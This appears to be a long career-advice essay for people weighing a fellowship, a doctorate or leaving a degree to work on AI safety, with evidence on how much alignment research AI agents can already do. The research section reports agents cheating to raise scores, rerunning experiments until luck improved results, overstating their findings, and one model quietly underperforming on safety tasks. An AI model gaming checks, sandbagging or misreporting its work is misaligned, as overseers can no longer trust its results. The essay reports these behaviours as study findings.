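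AI can't replace savings the way it can replace a skill, and savings may matter more if AI drives wages down. 80,000 Hours suggests saving more to depend less on government redistribution. For a young person who wants to enter AI safety, savings are more immediately useful for funding a long job search or a few months of unpaid work. If entry-level hiring stays slow, six months of savings will cover less of the search than they used to. But saving takes time in a paid job, and someone who expects transformative AI by 2029 and is saving to help reduce its risks should plan to spend most of the money before then.

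## How much AI safety research AI can already do

The earlier examples used invented rates for how fast skills lose value, but several groups published measurements for research skills in 2026. These matter to the student because both offers lead towards research, and both make sense only if people can still contribute to it when the training ends, which is in about a year for the fellowship and more than five years for the doctorate. So far, AI agents do very well when they can check their progress against a score, and much worse when they have to decide what is worth doing or whether a result is meaningful.

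### Fixing failures that already have a test

Many safety researchers retrain models to stop particular kinds of misbehavior. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this job to Claude Opus 4.8 agents. The ten failures they chose included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, spent about half an hour training a small open model, received a score based on three to five public tests, and then tried again. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

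Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* compared the agents with 28 people who were paid to propose methods for the same tests. These people had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each published on at least one of the ten failures tested, and had up to eight hours per idea. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the failures. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, and the human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea improved the score without damaging the model.

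The test favored the agents, because the people had one attempt each and never saw a result, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well partly by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. But a person would need a great deal of time to try 150 methods, at $150 an hour versus about $4 for an agent. And in a fairer test, 30 runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. So a newcomer would probably add little by suggesting where to start on a problem like this.

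The agents depended on what people had already published. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach from a single 2023 paper. When the team took away the survey of earlier research, the share of the sycophancy gap that the agents closed fell from 29% to 21%, although this was a single run.

The methods also worked on larger models and on a test the agents never saw. In a trial closer to what AI companies do, Claude Sonnet 5 spent around 60 hours retraining an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. The retrained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, and the version Anthropic released scored 72%. The scores are close, but the audit could not detect failures outside those ten.

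In the earlier *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave agents a more open problem, in which a strong model had to learn with only a weaker one as its teacher. This is a small-scale version of people supervising an AI more capable than they are. The problem still had a clear score, with 1 meaning that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. According to Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, the agents reached 0.97, far above the starting point that human researchers had tuned, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

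### Choosing the next experiment

A good researcher also wastes few experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this by separating the design of experiments from the programming. The tested model described each experiment to a coding agent, which ran it on a single chip and reported back, until they had used 40 hours of computing. The eight tasks came from AI research in general, though at least one concerned making a model resist adversarial prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn also had 24 experts work this way, without AI help in designing experiments or interpreting results, and kept the best human attempt at each task.

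Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as those best attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from noise. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest human participants first measured how much results varied from run to run, then ignored any gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1, another Claude model, rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Models also seemed to rely on having a score to aim at. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, two models' efficiency fell by half or slightly more, though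 four tasks are too few to rule out chance.

None of the 540 classified model submissions contained an element that was new to the research literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions, so the comparison doesn't show that people are more original. Most researchers combine and adapt known methods most of the time, and agents have become competitive at this part of the work.

### Research without a score to aim at

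AI agents do worse when they have to carry out a whole project. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had never seen. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. Assessed generously, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method also made training much slower, and correcting for this and for work outside the rules reduced the figure to 15%. Claude Fable 5 did not improve on the existing baseline.

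Both models also reran nearly identical training until they got a better result by chance, and their write-ups overstated how new and useful the work was. Owen and Bye point out that a person would therefore have to check all of it, which removes much of the benefit. Newer models that had probably learned the paper's contents in training still could not fully match it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out the idea as well as in coming up with it.

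*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* summarises a test in which Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. The agents did all of the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, though other recent tests had similar results. *FrontierML* (Radar Digital, 2026) reports that in a November benchmark, five models fell below the target on 25 machine-learning problems for which they had to devise their own experiments and measures of success. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models met 65% of the requirements when Epoch AI tested them on its own staff's work on AI, including planning research projects.

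Only one of these studies looks directly at choosing safety research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which proposal in each pair experienced researchers preferred. The best model, Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would agree 77% of the time. Guessing would average 50%, but with only 92 pairs it would reach 60% about one time in 25. Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) describes a rerun in which two newer models scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The models released between August and November therefore brought no visible progress on this task, while efficiency on TasteVal was doubling every three months.

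The human figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark keeps only judgements they felt strongly about. A commenter on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that the model had used few tokens and no web search, so neither had considered the proposals carefully. The benchmark also treats experts' preferences as the correct answers, and these may differ from what would have worked. If the whole field shares a mistaken view of which research is promising, a model that correctly disagrees would score badly.

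### What the companies report

AI companies publish their own measures of how much AI contributes to their work, which describe real work but are hard to compare. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised that work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Google DeepMind reported that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of its code changes, and that AI had not significantly sped up its progress. FutureSearch notes that DeepMind lists its Gemini 4 Argon model as not having reached the company's thresholds for automating and accelerating machine-learning research.

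The two figures may be closer than they sound. If Claude led 26% of the work at Anthropic, people led the other 74% and also supervised Claude's share. DeepMind counts code changes, and its 88% includes changes that a person steered for a minute. Neither figure separates safety research from other work, so a student cannot tell from them what an AI safety team would still need a person to do.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern" and aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026). OpenAI may miss that target, but the date is about six months after the student's fellowship would end and four years before the doctorate would. For now, people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (November 30).

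### If AI soon does most of the research

People who expect research to be automated soon often welcome it, because safety research has too few people. Wen and colleagues think a shortage of human researchers holds alignment back today, since there are far more promising directions than people to pursue them. *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment* argues that alignment might need a lot of labour quickly in the future, and that human researchers are slow and few. In *Import AI 455*, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave his view that by May 2026 AI could already automate a major component of AI research and development and speed up everyone working on it.

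If they are right, much early human research will turn out to have been worth little. Suppose, for illustration, that from 2029 AI systems do as much safety research each year as 10,000 people. A result that took one researcher all of 2028 would then save those systems less than an hour. A researcher who spent 2028 learning to get such results would also have wasted the year.

However, this applies only to work that can wait. If developers need a method in 2028 to decide whether they can trust the systems of 2029, they can't leave those systems to develop it. Work that improves the automated research also keeps its value, because it affects everything the AI does afterwards. So does the skill of directing many agents. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods that pass them, and people refine what the agents find. One person who picks a bad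 test could misdirect five agents for two days, and later perhaps thousands for a month.

On this reading, a doctorate spent improving methods on public benchmarks would be a poor use of time, and three months of the same work in a fellowship would not be much better. The student would gain more from learning how to define a problem precisely enough for agents to work on and how to catch agents that cheat. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of those, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to get another chance at a higher score.

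### If judgement remains the bottleneck

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are much less hopeful about handing alignment research over to AI. They worry that the research might appear to succeed when it has not, even if no AI is scheming to sabotage it. Alignment research includes vague tasks, such as deciding whether a body of evidence shows that a model is safe, and people cannot easily check an AI's work on them. Agents could make systematic errors on these tasks that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then train the next model, wrongly confident that it was aligned.

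Chen and colleagues agree that their results may not carry over to such tasks. They picked failures with public tests partly because flawed human judgement could do less harm there. Their experiment doesn't contradict the argument of Bowkis and colleagues, because the two concern different parts of safety research. The two readings differ on how much of the important work is vague, which nobody has measured.

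Even the checks people do now go wrong fairly often. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run left a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon. Researchers who looked through them often misunderstood what had happened. Models told to raise a score sometimes cheated blatantly, and at other times missed the point of the question the score was meant to represent. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

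If these problems last, someone who has spent years learning how experiments mislead people will stay valuable, perhaps more so as the volume of AI research grows. This is the best argument in these studies for building skills first. A person with shallow training might accept the write-ups that Owen and Bye found misleading, and an organisation that relied on that person would be worse off than one that had run fewer experiments.

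But expertise that takes a long time to build need not come from a doctorate. The 28 researchers in the Chen study had spent an average of 2.5 years in the field, half the length of the student's course, although many may have trained elsewhere first. Experts also may not catch what AI misses. Even after discussion, and counting only the pairs of proposals they felt sure about, experienced researchers would still disagree about a quarter of the time on which was better.

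Some kinds of judgement are safer from automation than others. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of experiments, and the ability to do this is much of what people mean by a researcher's intuition. The models have already closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best prediction that random variation allows. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030 (95% interval October 2029 to December 2031), so a student who graduated in 2032 with excellent intuition about training runs might find it of little use. Skill at choosing which safety problem to work on looks more durable, but the evidence for this is only one benchmark and one rerun.

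### What to work on in the meantime

The two groups give rather similar advice on what people should do before automation goes further. Chen and colleagues want more work on failures that nobody can yet test for, because agents cannot search for a fix without a test. They suggest learning to predict which new failures the next generation of models will have, and turning a few examples of a newly found failure into a realistic test. They also worry about harmful behaviour that only appears when an agent works for days. Experiments on it take so long that automated safety research could fall behind capabilities research, where feedback comes sooner.

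*Can we safely automate alignment research* favours starting with empirical research, where AI is strongest, and using it to test methods for evaluating AI's work on harder questions. These methods include supervising systems that outperform their supervisors and detecting whether a model is scheming. Someone who helped build them in 2027 would have done useful work whichever reading was correct, because the methods would improve supervision if AI took over most research in 2029 and give human reviewers better tools if it didn't.

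The student can use this to compare offers. A fellowship project or thesis that designs a test for an unmeasured failure is worth more than one that raises a score on an existing test. A supervisor who has found errors in other people's experiments could teach more lasting skills than one who is mainly good at getting experiments to run. If that supervisor works at a university, the doctorate deserves a closer look, but they might instead be running the fellowship.

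Learning this kind of judgement could become harder as agents take over junior work. People have mostly learned to interpret experiments by running many of them, and in the Anthropic trial with 52 programmers, those who had an AI assistant learned less. But agents can run more experiments in a month than a student could alone in a year, and each result can show the student where their expectations were wrong. When Jaffe and Sherburn made a model think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result, and it used computing time somewhat more efficiently, although the difference could be due to chance. Students can also make a habit of writing down their predictions first.

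If OpenAI met its target and other companies followed quickly, the fellowship would lead to about six months of research before AI could take over most of that work, and the doctorate would lead to none. A student who expects this should consider whether research is the right job, since they might be useful for more years in policy, operations or communications.

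## How quickly newcomers can get into useful roles

Benjamin Todd said in May 2026 that it is "very possible" to get into non-research jobs in policy, operations or communications in a couple of months, even with no background in AI. A career adviser at 80,000 Hours, who has talked to hundreds of people who want to work on AI risks, thinks efficient and driven people from many backgrounds can switch within three months. Figures from training programmes and employers suggest these timelines are about right for people who already have a skill the field lacks, but too optimistic for most beginners who want to do research.

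### The route advisers recommend

Qureshi lists Todd's steps for newcomers, which begin with a crash course of 11 essential readings and a course from BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online. Newcomers also decide which kind of work suits them, talk to people at organisations they might join, apply widely, including to fellowships, and complete one real piece of work to show employers.

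The 80,000 Hours adviser says the basic reading and listening take a couple of dozen hours, or about seven weeks at half an hour a day. A BlueDot course adds 25 to 40 hours, which BlueDot says people can spread over several weeks or finish in one. By then, according to the adviser, a newcomer should be able to talk to someone in the field for half an hour and show that they understand the main problems and a few possible solutions. The adviser also recommends trying different kinds of work in projects that take a weekend or a few evenings, such as writing a response to a think-tank report.

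The adviser suggests spending perhaps a quarter of one's application time on dream jobs, half on the main target, and the rest on safer jobs outside AI safety, where one could spend a year building a particular skill. People with little relevant experience may need a job like that first, for instance in software engineering or a congressional office, in which case the three-month route leads to a year of training.

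Employers broadly agree that newcomers can get into useful roles quickly, at least outside research. 80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) covers 38 leaders of AI safety organisations. Several thought that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach enough about AI to someone who is talented or has one to three years' experience in a relevant skill, though this didn't apply to technical research. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty. So it takes a couple of months to add some knowledge of AI to a skill the person already has. A civil servant can do that, but a new graduate who wants to work in policy would usually need a year or more in government first.

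Others expect entry to take longer. *How to be an AI safety research engineer* recommends allowing about a year for training and job hunting. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on the accounts of 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and operations. They called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. People who had an easy time may have had less reason to take part, but these accounts still suggest that experience alone doesn't make entry quick.

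### How many people the programmes accept

Research fellowships are a common way in for researchers, but they reject most applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 round and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model screened out 212 applicants who clearly fell short. Another 1,187 were rejected based on their scores for research, technical and other skills. Mentors then considered the remaining 804 and ranked 189. Offers went to 6.4% of those who applied for empirical research and 3.8% of those who applied for policy and strategy, though people could apply for both.

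These odds are better than those in one researcher's 2025 account of thousands of people applying for fewer than 30 places, but they are getting worse. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* shows that completed applications rose by about 70% from the previous round. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, typically accepts about 3% of applicants and says that similar programmes accept 1–5%.

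The Horizon Fellowship places people in US policy roles in government and think tanks. Horizon (2026) reports that nearly 100% of its fellows find a host organisation, but this counts only people it has already selected. The process takes most of a year, since Horizon was advertising the 2027 fellowship by July 2026 and fellows begin work in the spring or summer of 2027. Horizon (2026) also describes a Career Accelerator that can support mid-career professionals through a transition of three to 12 months. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a secondhand profile, gives figures for what fellows do afterwards.

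| Programme | Length | Size or acceptance rate | What participants did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueDot courses (BlueDot) | 25–40 hours | More than 10,000 alumni | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months |
| MATS (MATS, MATS) | About 12 weeks | 5.7% accepted in summer 2026 | 75% of pre-2026 alumni now work in the field |
| Pivotal (Pivotal) | Nine weeks | About 3% accepted | Some of its 129 alumni work at the UK AI Security Institute, DeepMind and elsewhere |
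| Horizon Fellowship (Horizon, Longterm Wiki) | Placement of one to two years | 27 in a cohort | More than 90% moved into full-time policy jobs |

The last column mixes very different measures. BlueDot's 25% covers the first six months, while some MATS alumni have had several years to find work. The term "impactful role" could also mean many things.

### From a fellowship to a job

A MATS follow-up of fellows who stayed on for an extension after an early 2024 round gives a better idea of speed. Within five months, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, and another 22% were doing some related work. As of December 2024, a third were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a doctorate, only 6% worked at technical safety organisations, and 17% had not found employment. So most of these fellows were doing safety research fairly soon, but few had the kind of job a newcomer probably imagines.

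According to MATS, about 75% of fellows go on to a funded extension of six to 12 months. Someone who chose this path today could apply when the summer 2027 round opens on 17 December, do the programme from June to August, and finish the extension between February and August 2028, 14 to 20 months from now. But they would spend much of that time doing research with a mentor, so they might produce something useful by next autumn.

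The student with two offers has already passed the hardest stage of selection. Their risk comes after the fellowship, when they would compete for jobs with other recent fellows.

### Plenty of beginners, few managers

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, mostly in technical safety. Their organisations lacked senior people to supervise juniors, which kept some from growing even when they had the money. They hired people who could already work alone because nobody had time to train a beginner. They gave more weight to references from researchers they knew than to credentials, interviews or even publications.

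Job advertisements show the same preference. *AIS Hiring Snapshot (2026)* counted 69 open jobs at eight safety organisations in June. About 6%, or roughly four jobs, were open to people early in their careers, and 46% had an explicitly senior title. The count covers a small part of the field, and it leaves out jobs at the leading AI companies and any that employers fill without advertising. But four jobs are very few compared with the number of people who finish a fellowship each year.

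*Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, also concludes that the field has a good supply of young researchers but too few senior ones to mentor them. The supply of policy people is less reliable. 80,000 Hours found that employers had most trouble hiring chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Its *Scaling organisations making AI go well* adds chief operating officers, recruiting leads and programme managers to the list.

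The field can be short of people while good applicants fail to find work in it. In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum user argued that advisers should say plainly that only a handful of elite jobs exist. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied in February 2026 that many applicants have great credentials but lack the particular skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires. He added that a problem can need more people even when organisations lack the managers to take them on.

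Given this shortage, a manager with ten years' experience should probably apply now, since they already have the skills employers want and another two years in a large company would add little. For a beginner, the shortage is a reason to build skills first, provided the training enables them to work alone or lead others. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* says that strong software engineers could apply for some research jobs immediately, while a doctorate from one of the top ten machine-learning programmes would put someone on track to lead research. If the student's offer comes from such a programme, the doctorate would prepare them for a harder-to-fill job than the fellowship would, but this helps only if that job still exists in 2032.

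Beginners without years of job experience can sometimes still show that they work well alone. The hiring managers in BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* wanted a strong track record, but a few impressive projects could count as one. This is the best reason for the portfolio project in Todd's list.

### How much selection explains

MATS accepted 5.7% of this year's applicants, and a programme that selective would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. If 75% of this year's fellows go on to work in AI safety, the same share as in earlier cohorts, only about 4% of applicants will have entered the field through MATS. Some of the other applicants will find another way in, and so would many of the fellows if MATS did not exist.

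BlueDot has tried to estimate how many people entered AI safety because of its 2022 alignment course. When the course began, 18 participants were already working in the field more or less full-time. About two years later, 123 were, or 37% of the cohort. BlueDot used participants' initial plans and later accounts to estimate that 20 of the 105 newcomers, about 6% of all participants, would not have been in the field without the course. It thought it had helped the other 85 start sooner or find better work. The estimate relies on people's own accounts of what would have happened otherwise, and BlueDot had an interest in the result.

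In a 2025 survey of MATS alumni, 32 of 123 respondents said the programme had helped them by improving their research or technical skills, 30 mentioned a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, but even they credited the programme at least as much with making them easier to hire as with making them better researchers.

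MATS could test its effect more directly. In summer 2026, it made offers to 126 people and put 63 others on a waiting list after mentors had ranked them. Comparing what the two groups are doing in 2028 would give a much better estimate than any alumni survey can, although the people with offers had ranked higher to begin with.

Selection is also less accurate than the low acceptance rate suggests. MATS (2026) compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three earlier rounds, and found that the information in an application explained between 8% and 34% of the differences in ratings. A standard coding test helped predict who got in, but not how well they did. These predictions were weak partly because mentors rated only the people who got in, who differ less from one another than applicants do. Even so, some people MATS narrowly rejected would probably have done as well as some it accepted.

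The alumni figures are still relevant to the student. MATS-style programmes select people for the qualities employers look for, and the student has already been through such a selection. So their chance of working in the field afterwards may be close to 75%, whatever the cause. It's much harder to say how much the fellowship would raise that chance.

### Whether the advice is too encouraging

A forum post from October 2025 argued that advice to move into AI safety is probably miscalibrated, because advisers don't publish how many people try and fail, or how good those people were. The 80,000 Hours adviser's post has this problem. It reports that almost everyone the adviser had advised who found work in AI safety had followed the recommended steps, but not how many followed the same steps and didn't find work.

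The October post also explains why someone might reasonably attempt a switch that will probably fail. As a simplified example, suppose a person gives up half a year of ordinary work to look for a job that would add the equivalent of one extra year of ordinary work for each year they held it. If they expected to hold it for five years before transformative AI arrived, the search would break even at a 10% chance of success, so trying would be a sensible decision even though nine out of ten such people would fail.

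That calculation credits the person with everything they do in the job. If they displaced someone who would have done 80% as much good, they would add only a fifth as much, and the search would need a 50% chance of success. How much a typical entrant adds depends on how widely applicants differ in ability. If most have similar ability, the person hired is only a little better than the one displaced. If a few are far better than the rest, a large pool makes an employer more likely to find one of them, which could justify many failed attempts. According to the post, nobody has measured which is true.

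In one of the author's examples, where a few applicants are outstanding, the field would benefit most from a pool of about 11,600 people. But individuals would have reason to keep joining until the pool exceeded 178,000, because each bears only a small part of the cost of a failed attempt. The inputs are invented, including an engineer who stops donating $18,000 a year while job hunting, so the example shows only that the two pool sizes could be far apart. The author thought the problem was worst for mid-career professionals and probably less serious for people early in their careers, who give up less. The author also asked employers to publish how many applicants pass each stage, as MATS has since done.

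In the discussion of the Coefficient Giving grantmaker's case for capacity-building, one participant said they had often seen people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of becoming involved. This is evidence that a year can be enough, but it doesn't show how often people manage it.

Another participant was much less hopeful about research, guessing that of those who take up AI safety in earnest over the coming year, perhaps half will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. They agreed that this applied much less to policy and communications. If the guess is right, taking a long time to find a role is riskier for would-be researchers than the 17% without jobs in the MATS follow-up suggests, because those still looking in a year will have to match more capable AI systems.

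### Applying first or training first

Someone who tries to enter the field now and fails ends up training anyway, but starts later than if they had chosen training from the start. Whether to apply first therefore depends mostly on how much time the attempt takes.

Suppose the hazard rate is 0.2, a two-year course would make someone 25% more useful, and they would certainly find work afterwards. Starting work today is worth five years of ordinary work in expectation, and taking the course first is worth about 4.2, so an immediate job offer would be worth taking. But if the person first spent six months searching full-time, a job at the end would be worth 4.5, and the course, delayed by half a year, would be worth 3.8. The search would be worthwhile only if it had at least a 54% chance of success, which is far above the odds at any of these fellowships.

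Applying in the evenings while preparing for the course would cause no delay, and even a 3% chance of starting now instead of training would be worth about nine days of work. At Pivotal, the main form takes most people under an hour and each application to a mentor takes another 15 to 30 minutes. Only shortlisted applicants have further tasks. If someone nearly as good would otherwise take the place, the gain might fall to two days, which is still more time than most applicants would spend. A recruiter in *AMA*, a July 2025 question session with career advisers, also thought applications, work tests and interviews were unlikely to be wasted effort.

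If the course would increase the person's usefulness by more than 49%, they should take it even if they already have a job offer. In that case, applying first would help only by showing them what to learn.

Applying to several programmes raises the chance of getting at least one offer. Ten applications with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance if the outcomes were independent. The real chance is lower because programmes look for similar things, so a person rejected by one is more likely to be rejected by others.

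A rejection is also informative, especially if applicants know how far they got. Someone rejected at the first screen probably needs substantial training or a different role, while someone whom mentors considered but did not choose may need only one good project or another try. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that in summer 2026 mentors ranked 15.2% of people who had applied in an earlier round, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Among those who reached the final stage for empirical research, mentors ranked 25.9% of returning applicants and 14.6% of first-time applicants, although the two groups had almost the same average application score.

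These figures make it unlikely that an early rejection does much harm to a later application, which weakens one reason to wait until fully prepared. They don't show that a year of training after a rejection more than doubles an applicant's chances, because people who came close the first time are more likely to reapply, and those who have learned nothing since may not.

For most people, it is better to apply before building more skills, as long as they keep their job or course while applying and have already decided what to do if nobody accepts them. Someone who resigns, searches for six months and then takes any course with places left has lost time and probably chosen the training badly. Building skills first is better for people who know they lack something an employer requires, such as someone with no government experience who wants to advise a minister.

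The student may not have to choose between the two offers yet. A fellowship on the MATS calendar would end on 20 August 2027, before many doctorates begin. By then the student would have a mentor's opinion of their research and might have an offer of a funded extension, though probably not a permanent job. The people MATS interviewed warned that three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close supervision. The student could ask their mentor which they seem to be. If the mentor thinks they need close supervision, and the doctoral supervisor is good at teaching people to work alone, the doctorate would address the weakness that employers care about most.

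## The cost of a wrong bet on a degree, a doctorate or a resignation

An unsuccessful fellowship application takes a few evenings, but someone who gives up a university place or a salaried job to work on AI safety can lose years. How many years they lose depends on when transformative AI arrives and on whether they can go back to what they left.

### Students who left over AI

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and dropped out because she feared that AGI might kill her before she could graduate. Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* reports that she told Forbes this in 2025, by which time she was a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and had no plans to go back. She was still writing the ML Safety Newsletter in March 2026. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has no undergraduate degree either. According to *AI safety researcher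 career review*, an older profile from 80,000 Hours, he left university, began machine-learning research on his own and eventually got an internship at Google Brain. People can do well in the field without a degree, but nobody seems to have counted the students who left for Blair's reason and found no job.

Nikola Jurkovic sympathized with Blair's choice. He told Forbes that if AI is about to automate someone's career, "every year spent in college is one year subtracted from your short career". This assumes that the student could otherwise do a full year of useful work and learns nothing useful at college, which is rarely true of a 19-year-old. At the time, he expected AGI in about four years. On that forecast, a student who enrolled in 2023 would normally graduate two years before AGI arrived, so his argument gives a reason to hurry but doesn't support Blair's fear of dying before graduation.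 Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, told Forbes that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. Progress since then has been faster than most forecasters expected, but the five-year period doesn't end until 2030.

A student in Atlanta weighed the same decision in *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, written after one year of a computer science degree. The student gave short timelines as one of the main reasons to leave, and noted that the AI safety community mostly gathers in Berkeley and Washington. The main reason to stay was maturity, since the student had not yet taken any very hard courses and suspected that AI safety might need a deeper grounding than they had. They also called their own belief in short timelines "pretty unprincipled" and planned to decide by 2027.

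This student did not see the choice as all or nothing. They estimated that their effort on the degree had fallen from about 65% of capacity in the first term to 40% in the second as they did more AI safety work, and they expected about 15% in the next. Dropping out would therefore free much less time than it might seem. One commenter suggested switching to an easier subject that would take perhaps 15 hours a week, and keeping the degree as insurance in case transformative AI takes longer to arrive.

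### What the insurance pays

A degree pays off in full only if AI comes late. Over a 50-year working life, an American man with a bachelor's degree earns about $655,000 more than a man with a similar background and school record who stopped at high school. For women the difference is about $450,000. Spread evenly, that is about $13,000 a year for men and $9,000 for women. If AI ended ordinary employment ten years after graduation, a man would have gained about $130,000, and probably less, because the gap tends to widen with age.

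Most of the pay gain from a degree comes from finishing it. Caplan's *The Signs of Signaling* gives an average gain of 34.1% for the graduation year and 5.1% for an ordinary year. Compounding these figures shows roughly how much pay a student would give up by leaving for good at different points.

| Leaves after | Pay compared with a high-school graduate | Further rise from finishing | Years of study left |
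|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 5% more | 48% | Three |
| Two years | 10% more | 41% | Two |
| Three years | 16% more | 34% | One |

A first-year student who leaves frees three years for other work, while a student who leaves just before the final year saves only one year and gives up most of the degree's value. The Atlanta student therefore has a much better case for leaving now than they would in 2028. The student with two offers should finish the master's in any case, because Caplan also finds that a graduate diploma raises pay by about 18% beyond the effect of the years of study.

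Students who finish may have been more persistent from the start, so these averages may overstate what a capable person loses by leaving. Correcting for measured ability hardly changes the pattern, but test scores don't measure persistence. Caplan attributes the pattern to employers, who don't know why someone failed to finish and treat them like the average person without a degree.

AI safety is a small field, so employers there often know why someone left a degree. A hiring manager may even admire the decision, and a mentor's reference can replace the diploma. The missing degree becomes a problem if AI is late, the safety job has ended and the person applies somewhere their mentor is unknown, such as an insurance company. Dale Belman and John Heywood found in 1997 that the pay bonus for a diploma was large at ages 24 to 30, moderate at 31 to 40 and small after that, according to Econlib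 (2012). Someone who leaves at 20 and needs an ordinary job at 27 would therefore face the penalty when it is largest.

### Leave of absence and withdrawal

A student can avoid most of this loss by taking a leave of absence, which keeps their place open. Harvard's *Leaves of Absence* describes a leave as an indefinite pause before a student returns to finish the degree, and lists work experience among the usual reasons. About 235 students a year take one.

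A student who withdraws gives up their place and may have to reapply. MIT's *Undergraduate Withdrawal and Readmission Practices* (2016) reported that about 150 undergraduates a year applied to return, and that 65–75% of first-time applicants succeeded. Most of the rest got in on a later attempt. The report recommended that MIT create a leave of absence. Its figures are ten years old and include students who left because of illness or poor grades, so they are a poor guide to the chances of someone who left for a job. Still, a one-in-three risk of refusal is large, and a student might avoid it by filing for a leave of absence instead of withdrawing.

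A student who takes a leave of absence loses little whether or not transformative AI comes soon. If it arrives while they are away, they were working on the problem when it mattered. If AI progress stalls, they graduate at 24 instead of 22, with two years' experience that their classmates lack. Their main loss is two years of a graduate's salary.

Foreign students have less freedom to take a leave. MIT's *Withdrawals or Leaves of Absence* warns that they may not be able to keep a valid visa during a leave and would then have to go home, which would defeat the purpose of a leave taken for a safety job in Berkeley. Harvard's *Considering a leave of absence* tells visa holders to talk to an adviser before deciding and adds that the date a student declares a leave has financial consequences. A student who depends on a grant should ask in writing whether it will still be available in two years.

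### Gleave's case for a doctorate

Starting a doctorate is a bet that transformative AI will come late. If it arrives in 2029, a student who enrolled in 2027 will not have finished their thesis. But if it arrives in 2045, someone who turned down a doctoral place may have missed the best training available for leading research.

Researchers have long recommended doctorates as a way into the field. In 2018 Jan Leike, who then worked on safety at DeepMind, advised anyone who could get a doctorate in machine learning to do so, because the field most lacked people with one "or equivalent experience". In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he also advised publishing at least one paper before applying and finding a supervisor with a lot of time.

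Adam Gleave, a co-founder of the safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, renewed the argument for doctorates in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), after many newcomers had turned to quicker routes. He argues that a doctorate is a strong way to become very good at developing and evaluating research ideas. People need those skills to lead research, and a lack of research leads holds the field back. Many aspiring leads instead do independent research or take engineering jobs, which he thinks usually train them much worse. In the longer version, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan call a doctorate the right default for most people because it has a better track record than most alternatives.

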